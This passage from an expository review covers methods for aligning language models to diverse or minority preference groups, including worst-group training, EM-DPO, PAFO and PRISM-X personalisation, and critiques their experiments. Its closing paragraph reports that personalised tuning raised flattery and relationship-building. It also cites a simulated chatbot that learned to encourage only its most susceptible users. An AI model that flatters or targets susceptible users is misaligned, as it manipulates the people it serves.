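They motivate this with a theorem about using one reward for everyone. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far the resulting model falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound grows with how distinctive the group's preferences are and is proportional to one minus the group's share of the labels. For two equally distinctive groups, it is nine times as large for a group with 10 per cent of the labels as for one with 90 per cent.

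The method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between finding which group's reward best explains each annotator's choices and refitting the rewards to those assignments. It could identify members of N by their habit of picking plain answers, if the log records which labels came from the same person.

A separate reward for N has to be learned from N's labels alone, and there may be very few of them. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated a small experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which a model writes film reviews for a majority that likes positive reviews and a minority that likes concise ones. The minority's score fell as its share of the labels fell from 20 to 1 per cent. MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect small groups, brought the minority close to parity with the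 majority only once its share reached about 20 per cent.

One remedy is for groups to share part of the reward model. All the labels help to learn a common set of features, such as correctness or brevity, and each group's labels only have to determine how much that group values each feature. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that the error in a group's reward then shrinks as the whole log grows, rather than as the group's own part of it grows. This can't hold for a group with no labels. If N had none, a model could learn from M's labels what plain language looks like, but not that N wants it.

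The table shows the minority's average score in two tasks. In the first, the majority wanted concise reviews and the minority wanted mostly positive but also concise ones. In the second, a model explained school mathematics, and the majority mainly wanted brevity while the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. Training on the true rewards gave the minority a score of 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for mathematics.

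| Minority share of labels | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In the mathematics task, separate rewards did better once the minority's share reached 15 per cent, presumably because the minority then had enough labels of its own. The mathematics scores for separate rewards were also erratic, and worse at 5 per cent than at 1 per cent, so chance probably plays a larger part than the small reported margins suggest. In both tasks, the researchers gave the groups a shared preference, which favours their method. They also used automatic scores in place of human judgements.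 These results don't include the majority's scores, so they don't show how the minority's gains affected the majority.

### Preparing for several shifts at once

Besides the mix of groups, use can differ from the log in how people phrase their prompts and which answer they prefer. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) adds protection against both of these changes.

TPO limits how far the groups' weights can move from their shares of the log. In the two-group log, a limit of 20 percentage points would let N's weight rise from 10 to 30 per cent. A would then keep 51 per cent of the weighted labels, and at β = 0.1 the model would write A 62 per cent of the time. A limit of 22 points or more would bring back the stalemate.

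To prepare for new phrasings, the method slightly alters the model's internal representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most, then trains on the altered version. For changes in preference, it assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the labels might flip, which adds a penalty of ρ times the fitted reward difference whenever the model agrees with the label. Training on a single label then stops at a difference of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.9 when ρ is 0.05, whereas ordinary DPO would keep increasing the difference indefinitely.

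Jian and Yang tested the method on short texts that express emotions, with preferences generated from reward functions. The table shows the percentage of pairs that a Qwen model with half a billion parameters ranked correctly, first on average and then for the worst-off group.

| Protection against changes in | No shift | New mix of groups | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary DPO) | 86.9 / 77.8 | 81.8 / 76.2 | 82.6 / 76.4 |
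| Groups only | 84.9 / 77.3 | 83.0 / 76.8 | 82.1 / 76.1 |
| Preferences only | 85.6 / 78.3 | 82.8 / 78.0 | 83.2 / 76.1 |
| Prompts only | 85.9 / 83.8 | 82.8 / 80.4 | 84.4 / 79.7 |
| All three | 87.0 / 85.1 | 84.6 / 81.7 | 85.3 / 79.9 |

The full method helped the worst-off group in every column without lowering the average, but most of the improvement came from altering the prompts. The groups-only version, which Jian and Yang equate with group-robust DPO, had hardly any benefit. Even when the mix of groups changed, which is the problem it was designed for, it raised the worst group's accuracy by only 0.6 points, and it made almost no difference on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

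The groups in this experiment were six clusters of similar texts, so the results provide little evidence about groups of people who disagree. If two groups judge the same pair differently, making the model less sensitive to phrasing can't reconcile their judgments. The method's theoretical bound on the error also shrinks only with the fourth root of the smallest group's sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels for that group.

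### What does the average user pay?

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-group training can be too cautious and lower average performance. They suggest minimising a mixture that puts weight $1-\chi$ on the average loss and $\chi$ on the worst group's loss. In the two-group example, with the average taken over the 90–10 log, any $\chi$ above 0.24 produces the same stalemate as pure worst-group training.

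In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) aim for a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one group better off and none worse off. Their method starts with a reward model trained on everyone's labels, which mostly reflects the majority, and trains a copy further on each minority's labels. It then trains a single reward model to imitate whichever of these models matches the labeller's group, while also fitting the original labels. Developers need to know people's groups only during training.

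The finished model does need other information about the user, namely an identifier and some of their past choices. Everyone can gain only because this information lets the model tell members of M and N apart.

Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on two datasets with constructed populations. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15 per cent of users whose preferences had the least support from others. In DSP, three rare types of user each made up 5 per cent. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer the user preferred.

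| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, minority labels count more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Personalised, then trained on the minority alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

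Zhao and colleagues emphasise PAFO's 43-point gain for DSP's minority over a single reward model shared by all users. Personalisation accounts for 38 of those points and PAFO's own training for about 5. Giving minority labels more weight also improved results for both groups on Personal-LLM, but on DSP it made the majority's results worse and lowered average accuracy from 77.1 to 75.8 per cent, while PAFO raised the average to 78.1. Training on the minority alone would have lowered it to about 54 per cent.

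These experiments suggest that a model that can recognise members of a minority can serve them modestly better with little or no loss for other users. They measure how well reward models predict choices, and nobody used those reward models to train a chatbot.

### When a high loss misleads

Worst-group training gives more weight to groups with high loss, as if high loss meant poor service, but some of the loss only reflects how unpredictable people's choices are. Suppose the prompt names the user's group and the model fits both groups in the example perfectly. N's loss is almost zero because its members nearly always pick B. M's loss is still 0.58 because its members pick B about a quarter of the time and no model can predict when. The algorithm would shift nearly all the weight to M, although the model already serves M as well as possible and M's members care much less about the answer than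 N's do.

Noisy labels make this worse. In a log where everyone belongs to M except a few people who click at random, the developer might record the random clickers as a separate group. If the model can't tell who is asking, the clickers' loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model favours neither answer more than its reference does. Minimising the largest group loss therefore means learning nothing from M. A few careless annotators could block training on any prompt they share with others.

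Reward-based methods have a similar weakness. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a rule that identifies the worst-off group as the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most evenly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is the group with the weakest measured preferences. People who click at random appear to have no preferences, so the rule would identify a group of them as the worst-off.

A low worst-group loss can also be misleading. In one set of simulations by Ramesh and colleagues, the squared-loss version of their method achieved a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training, but the answers it chose were further from the best available for the worst-off group.

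Subtracting from each group's loss the lowest loss a model could achieve for that group alone would remove much of the problem. The random clickers' remaining loss would then be small, and the model would write A 99 per cent of the time for M's members. In the original example with M and N, the model would almost always write B. But the developer would have to estimate this lowest loss from each group's own labels. A flexible model can memorise a small set of labels, which would make the achievable loss look too low and the group look worse served than it is.

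The choice of groups matters more here than with fixed weights, because even a tiny group can determine the result. Like fixed weights, the method doesn't help a group that the developer hasn't separated out, such as blind graduates. Dividing people more finely would protect more groups, but each would have fewer labels, and the group that appears worst off would be more likely to be just the one with the noisiest labels. Clustering can find groups without demographic records, but the clusters may follow topics or writing style instead of needs.

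### Can comparisons show who is worst off?

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection to maximising the lowest reward. Choices reveal only differences in reward, so we could add 100 to N's reward for every answer and still fit N's labels, but N would no longer look like the worst-off group.

In the two-group example, the result depends entirely on each group's zero point. The table assumes a neutral reference model and β = 0.1. Every row fits the labels equally well.

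| Each group's reward is zero for | M's rewards for A and B | N's rewards for A and B | How often the max-min policy writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer it likes less | 1 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 91% |
| The answer it likes more | 0 and −1 | −10 and 0 | 9% |
| An even mix of both answers | 0.5 and −0.5 | −5 and 5 | 50% |

Average reward doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes the average for both answers by the same amount. Suppose a rule combines the groups' rewards for an answer into one number, and must rank the answers the same way for all rewards that fit the labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a rule must be affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), so it can't be the minimum of the groups' rewards.

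The proof slightly overstates the result, since the exponential of a weighted sum ranks answers the same way as the sum but is not affine. That exception doesn't help max-min. A developer who wants to favour N can still give its reward a larger weight in the sum, but has to choose the weight in advance rather than let it depend on which group is worst off.

Defenders of max-min could reply that the developer should choose a sensible zero for each group's rewards. The second row of the table measures how far each group falls short of its favourite answer, and the third measures how much each group gains over the reference model. Neither measure changes if someone adds 100 to a group's rewards. The proposition doesn't cover these measures, because it applies to rules that use only the rewards for the answer being evaluated, and these measures also use the rewards for other answers. Shirali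 and colleagues note the same exception for the Borda count.

A drawback of ranking answers by their largest shortfall is that an irrelevant answer can change the order of the others. B initially beats A, because B leaves M 1 unit short and A leaves N 10 units short. Suppose we add an answer C that M likes 20 units more than A and N likes 100 units less than B. C ranks last, but it raises M's shortfall to 20 units for A and 21 for B. A now beats B, even though both groups rate A and B the same as before.

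The proposition also doesn't apply to group-robust DPO, because that method's loss depends only on reward differences. But the method has its own built-in baseline, since it measures each group's progress from the reference model. Every group starts training with a loss of 0.69, even if the reference model already serves M well and N badly, so the method doesn't account for any inequality that existed before training.

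Mukherjee and colleagues defend max-min by assuming that rewards are a linear function of known features of the prompt and answer. This rules out arbitrary constants and makes the groups' rewards formally comparable. But each group's reward is then zero where the features are zero, and there is no reason to think that M and N would be equally satisfied at that point.

The best reply is to collect evidence other than comparisons. A developer could ask readers in both groups to act on the answer about the medicine and record how many take the right dose. If 95 per cent of M and 40 per cent of N take the right dose, N is worse served, whatever zero point is chosen for each group's reward. The developer could then train for the group with the lowest success rate, if the model can write an answer that helps that group.

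## Can a model learn each group's preferences separately?

When the prompt names the user's group, one model can give M and N different answers. Without that label, a developer must find out which types of user the log contains, learn what each type prefers, and recognise a user's type when they ask a question.

### What the log has to record

An ordinary preference pair doesn't say who gave the label. In their PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues note that several widely used datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Chatbot Arena and WildChat, lack stable user identifiers or detailed information about users. PRISM and Community Alignment record who preferred what. What a developer can learn depends on how much the log links together:

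| What the log records | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| One choice between two answers from each anonymous person | Hidden types only under strong assumptions |
| One choice among three or more answers from each anonymous person | The range of preferences, if answers vary enough and preferences have a simple form |
| Two labels from the same person | Roughly how much people differ about a pair |
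| A label from every type on every pair | The average reward across types |
| Many varied labels from the same person | That person's own preferences |

Recording a characteristic such as country avoids the search for hidden types, but it assumes that people's preferences divide along that line.

### Why two answers hide what three can reveal

When each person chooses between two answers only once, the choices can't always reveal the types of users behind them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, using a case in which half of the users like plain language and the other half like technical language just as strongly. Every pair then splits 50–50. The log would look the same if nobody cared about language, however many people it contained.

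Now suppose each person picks a favourite from a technical answer, a middling one and a plain one, and each step towards their preferred style is worth 2 units of reward. Someone who likes plain language picks the plain answer 87 per cent of the time, the middling one 12 per cent and the technical one 2 per cent. In the divided population, the three answers get 44, 12 and 44 per cent of the choices. In the indifferent population, each gets a third, so the middling answer's low share in the divided population shows that people disagree.

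Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 econometrics theorem that shows when such choices can determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires each person's reward to be a weighted sum of known features, such as length or reading level. The answers must vary along all of these features, what people see must be unrelated to what they like, and extreme preferences must not be too common. The condition about what people see often fails when users write their own prompts, for the reasons Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave.

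Three answers to a single prompt are not enough to separate two types either. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) cites a proof that even full rankings of $n$ answers can't separate $(n+1)/2$ or more types. The theorem therefore depends on combining choices across many sets of answers that share the same features.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that pairwise choices identify a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry types over five or more answers, except in vanishingly rare special cases. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they call binary comparisons "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences. The exceptions include two equally large groups with exactly opposite preferences.

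Counting the unknowns suggests why five answers are needed. With $n$ answers, each type has $n-1$ unknown reward differences, and the types' relative size is one more unknown. Four answers give six pairwise win rates for seven unknowns, whereas five give ten for nine. But the proof assumes exact win rates for every pair, and a preference log usually has one or two labels on a couple of answers to each prompt.

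People of the same type may still give different labels, because a forced choice can hide responses such as a tie. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when split labels reflect these hidden responses and when they reflect lasting differences between people.

### Sorting people and training models together

Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation-maximisation, the procedure that MaxMin-RLHF uses to assign annotators to groups. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, trains a separate model for each of $K$ types:

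1. Make $K$ copies of the reference model, assume the types are equally common, and use a rough clustering of annotators as a starting point.
2. For each annotator, calculate how well each copy predicts all of that person's choices, and convert the results into probabilities of belonging to each type.
3. Set each type's share to its average probability across annotators.
4. Train each copy with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that copy's type.
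5. Return to step 2 with the updated copies.

If $\lambda_k$ is the share of type $k$, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that copy $k$ gives to annotator $i$'s choice number $j$, then the probability in step 2 is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\lambda_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\lambda_l\prod_j P_l(c_{ij})}$$

This calculation gives someone who picks B three times out of three an 85 per cent chance of belonging to N. It works well once the copies have learned the preferences of M and N. Early in training they haven't, so the algorithm can settle on a poor grouping. A very small group may never get its own copy, because splitting a large group in two could improve the predictions more.

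The test of EM-DPO used simulated users who answered survey questions according to their country's poll results. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions. The table shows how often the best copy for each country ranked unseen pairs correctly.

| Country and share of users | Ordinary DPO | EM-DPO | DPO with known countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia, 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
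| Mexico, 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan, 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gained 2.9 points, but the second smallest lost 1.7. The average, weighted by group size, rose by only 0.3 points. The best copy for each country was chosen using that country's own test data, so the test didn't measure whether a deployed system would send a British user to the right copy.

In a second test, 30 per cent of simulated users had one personality, 30 per cent had its exact opposite and 40 per cent had a third. Each user made one choice. When users chose between two options, EM-DPO's accuracy for the two opposed types was 52 and 55 per cent. With three options, it was 58 per cent for both. When users' types were known, DPO reached 76 and 77 per cent, so the third option closed only part of the gap. Some of the gain may simply come from the extra information in each choice, since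 picking a favourite from three answers ranks it above two others.

When the model can't recognise a user's type, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the copies into one model. They measure each type's regret, which is how much less reward it gets from the combined model than from its own copy, and train to reduce the largest regret. Because regret is a difference between two rewards, it doesn't depend on where each group's reward scale has its zero. In the survey test, this method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. The largest regret was for Mexico, one of the larger groups, though Britain's also fell, from 0.78 to zero.

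### What two labels from one person can fix

Shirali and colleagues keep a single model but use linked labels to bring it closer to what is best for the average user. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average reward difference between two answers and $V$ its variance across people. Ordinary DPO treats the share of labels as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. Their correction adds the next term of a Taylor expansion:

$$P \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

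Two labels from the same person can reveal $V$, which anonymous labels can't. In the two-group log, the chance that one person would pick A on two separate occasions is 48.1 per cent. If everyone had the same mild preference for A, it would be 43.3 per cent, although A's overall share of the labels would be the same. The researchers train a model to predict this chance using pairs of different questions, so nobody has to label the same question twice.

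In a simulation with three equally large types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the correction favoured the answers with the highest average reward. In the medicine example, however, the correction makes the error worse, raising the fitted difference from 0.65 to about 0.87 in favour of A when the true average is 0.1 in favour of B. The formula assumes that disagreement has pulled the labels towards an even split, so it increases the lead of whichever answer is ahead. This is reasonable when preferences vary moderately around an average, but not when a small group has a very strong preference in the opposite direction.

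The average preference can be recovered exactly if every type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues assume the types are equally common, keep only the pairs on which all types agree, and apply DPO with the fitted difference multiplied by the number of types. If M and N are equally common, the odds that a unanimous pair favours A over B are $e^{1-10}$, or $e^{-9}$. Dividing the exponent by two gives −4.5, the correct average, whereas ordinary DPO fits −0.55.

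The drawback is that the method discards every pair on which M and N disagree, which is 73 per cent of them. Both types would pick A in only about one pair in 30,000, so we could learn from a log of ordinary size that B is better, but not by how much. If there were ten types and each chose at random, they would all agree on only one pair in 512.

Shirali and colleagues prove a limit on losses that depend on the answers only through the model and its reference. If there are more than three types, any such loss that reliably finds the best policy for the average user must ignore every pair on which types disagree. Their test on a Llama model doesn't show how much data this wastes, because they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. The model then ranked 71.7 per cent of test pairs in line with average reward, compared with 67.4 per cent for ordinary DPO.

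To use the disagreements as well, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the log with the average. Ordinary DPO can then learn from the new labels. This works only if each type has supplied enough labels to train its own reward model.

### Separate baselines for each group

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, start from user groups that are already known or that a clustering algorithm has found. Standard group relative policy optimisation writes several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch average. Their version compares each answer's reward $R$ with the past rewards of the user's group, which have mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$:

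$$\frac{R-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}$$

If answers for N usually score 0.3 and a new batch scores about 0.5, the standard method reinforces only the better half of the batch. The personalised version reinforces all of it, because every answer scores above N's usual 0.3.

Wang and colleagues' numerical example doesn't support their claim that this stops the training from suppressing minorities. In the example, three groups approve of 10, 50 and 90 per cent of answers. Standard training and the proposed formula both give these groups average signals of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6.

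The experiments are more favourable. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to predict which film a user watched next, with users clustered by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.9% | 12.5 |
| Inferring each user's hidden preferences (a rival method) | 75.3% | 23.2 |
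| Personalised, everyone in one cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 |
| Personalised, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| Personalised, 10 clusters, half the labels random | 74.3% | 12.0 |
| Personalised, 10 clusters, all labels random | 72.0% | 18.4 |
| Personalised, 20 clusters | 75.7% | 6.9 |
| Personalised, 50 clusters | 74.1% | 26.9 |

The rival method raised the average but nearly doubled the gap. The personalised version raised the average by a similar amount. It narrowed the gap with 20 clusters but widened it with 50, probably because some of the 50 had too little data. The figures omit the smallest clusters' results, so we can't tell whether those users gained. On two writing tasks, an AI judge preferred the personalised model's texts in every cluster, but in one task the clusters were just the star ratings of book reviews.

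On most measures, the new method also beat Group Distributional Preference Optimization, which learns from fixed pairs. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against offline training for such tasks. The comparison is uneven because they trained their method directly on the text-similarity scores they later used as test measures.

Little of the method works with a fixed log of preference pairs. It requires a reward for every new answer, so a developer with only a log would first have to learn each group's reward from that group's labels. Subtracting a group's average also has no effect on DPO, because it changes both answers' rewards by the same amount. The subtraction could help with slider ratings when a developer compares scores from different people, since some groups may rate everything generously.

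### Reward models for seven countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapt a general reward model to PRISM participants from Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. They first discard pairs on which the general model agrees with the local label, since these teach it little about the country. They then weight the remaining pairs by

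$$W = \min\Big(1,\; e^{(r_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_w)-r_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_l))/T}\Big)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the general model's reward, and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $T=1$, a label that contradicts the general model by 0.5 units gets a weight of 0.61, and one that contradicts it by 3 units gets 0.05. The aim is to learn subtle local differences without learning mistakes or extreme views. But if the general model had learned from M that technical answers are much better, N's labels for plain answers would get almost no weight.

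The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries for the smaller of two reward models, first on all local labels and then only on those that contradict the general model.

| Training | All local labels | Labels that contradict the general model |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0%, by definition |
| Ordinary training on local labels | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
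| Discarding only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Discarding and weighting | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Discarding and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Oh and colleagues report an average gain of 0.6 points over ordinary training, or 1.3 with tuned settings. The largest gain, 7 points, was for Mexico. With a larger reward model, the combined method did slightly worse than ordinary training. Weighting alone made the smaller model match distinctively local preferences less well. The researchers regard a high score on those labels as a possible sign of bias, so they don't count this as a failure. The study left out countries with 20 or fewer participants, so it doesn't test the method on the smallest groups.

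### Returning participants and their simulated doubles

PRISM-X is the strongest test of personalisation here, because real people judged models tuned on their own past choices. Kirk and colleagues gave each original PRISM participant ten learned vectors, which the model processes before the prompt as if they were words. Each person's vectors are a weighted mixture of a common set, so participants with few ratings can benefit from other people's ratings. Training also fits a generic set of vectors for people who aren't in the training data.

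The 530 returning participants chose the personalised model's opening reply as the best 31.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for the model tuned on pooled preferences, 22.0 per cent for the original model and 17.7 per cent for a model with a description of the user in its instructions. After full conversations, they rated the personalised model only 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. Their preferences had probably not changed much, since 92 per cent agreed that their instructions from 2023 still described what they wanted.

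Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may already be partly personal, because people who ask different questions often want different things, and the model can learn these differences from the prompts. Their main results average over all participants, so they don't show whether small groups gained more or less. Only 17 of the 530 participants rated their English below "advanced", so the study provides little evidence about readers like those in N.

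The researchers also gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it play that person. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants, but they picked the same favourite as their real counterpart only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Simulated users who instead read the real person's conversations picked the same favourite 40 per cent of the time, but overall they ranked the pooled model above the personalised one. The real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. The table compares the real participants with the simulated users who held their own conversations.

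| | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the first-listed model best | 24% | 45% |
| Ranked the last-listed model best | 29% | 7% |
| Flattery towards the model, from 1 to 10 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Natural, informal writing, from 1 to 10 | 7.3 | 2.3 |

The simulated users preferred general policy debates such as universal basic income, while only real people raised abortion or immigration to Britain. The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the real participants did, especially when discussing their emotional wellbeing. A simulation can therefore rank methods correctly for the average user and still misrepresent a small group. EM-DPO's gain for Britain may be unreliable for the same reason, since it also came from simulated users, although those users followed real poll results.

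### Wrong guesses, privacy and flattery

Personalisation helps most when the developer already has feedback from the user. In PRISM-X, a newcomer would get the generic vectors, which reflect what most participants liked. Someone who never rates answers would keep getting those vectors, so self-selection in feedback also affects who gets a personalised model. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes several methods that need only a few comparisons per person, including one that represents each user as a mixture of typical users. A mixture will fit a new user poorly if the log contains nobody like them.

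A wrong guess can also harm one group far more than another. If 10 per cent of users belong to N, a system that acts on the most likely type will write the technical answer until a reader has picked B twice, which raises the chance that they belong to N to 61 per cent. But a mistake does 10 units of harm to a member of N and 1 unit to a member of M, so the plain answer is the better choice whenever the chance that the reader belongs to N exceeds 9.1 per cent. The system should therefore start with plain answers and switch only for readers who show that they want technical ones. The developer can't learn the size of these harms from the labels and has to find it another way.

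In PRISM-X, personalising from a description based on age, gender and employment did worse than not personalising at all. Much of the gap came from shorter replies, and the study used small models, so better prompting might do more. Guessing preferences from demographic labels also treats people as typical of a category. Oh and colleagues warn that using country as a stand-in for culture can hide minorities within a country. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see which group the system has put them in, change it, or opt out.

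To infer someone's type, a company has to keep a linked record of their choices, and that record may include questions about health or money. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit feedback or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, and that of methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history at 53. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends asking each user a few well-chosen questions. For the medicine answer, asking the reader once whether they want simpler words could replace a long record of clicks.

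Learning what each person rewards can also make a model more flattering. Kirk and colleagues found that tuning raised flattery by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale and attempts to build a personal relationship by 0.6. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both. The figures combine the personalised and pooled models, so they don't show whether individual tuning has a larger effect. But a model that recognises individual users could learn which ones respond most to flattery, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to encourage only its most susceptible users.
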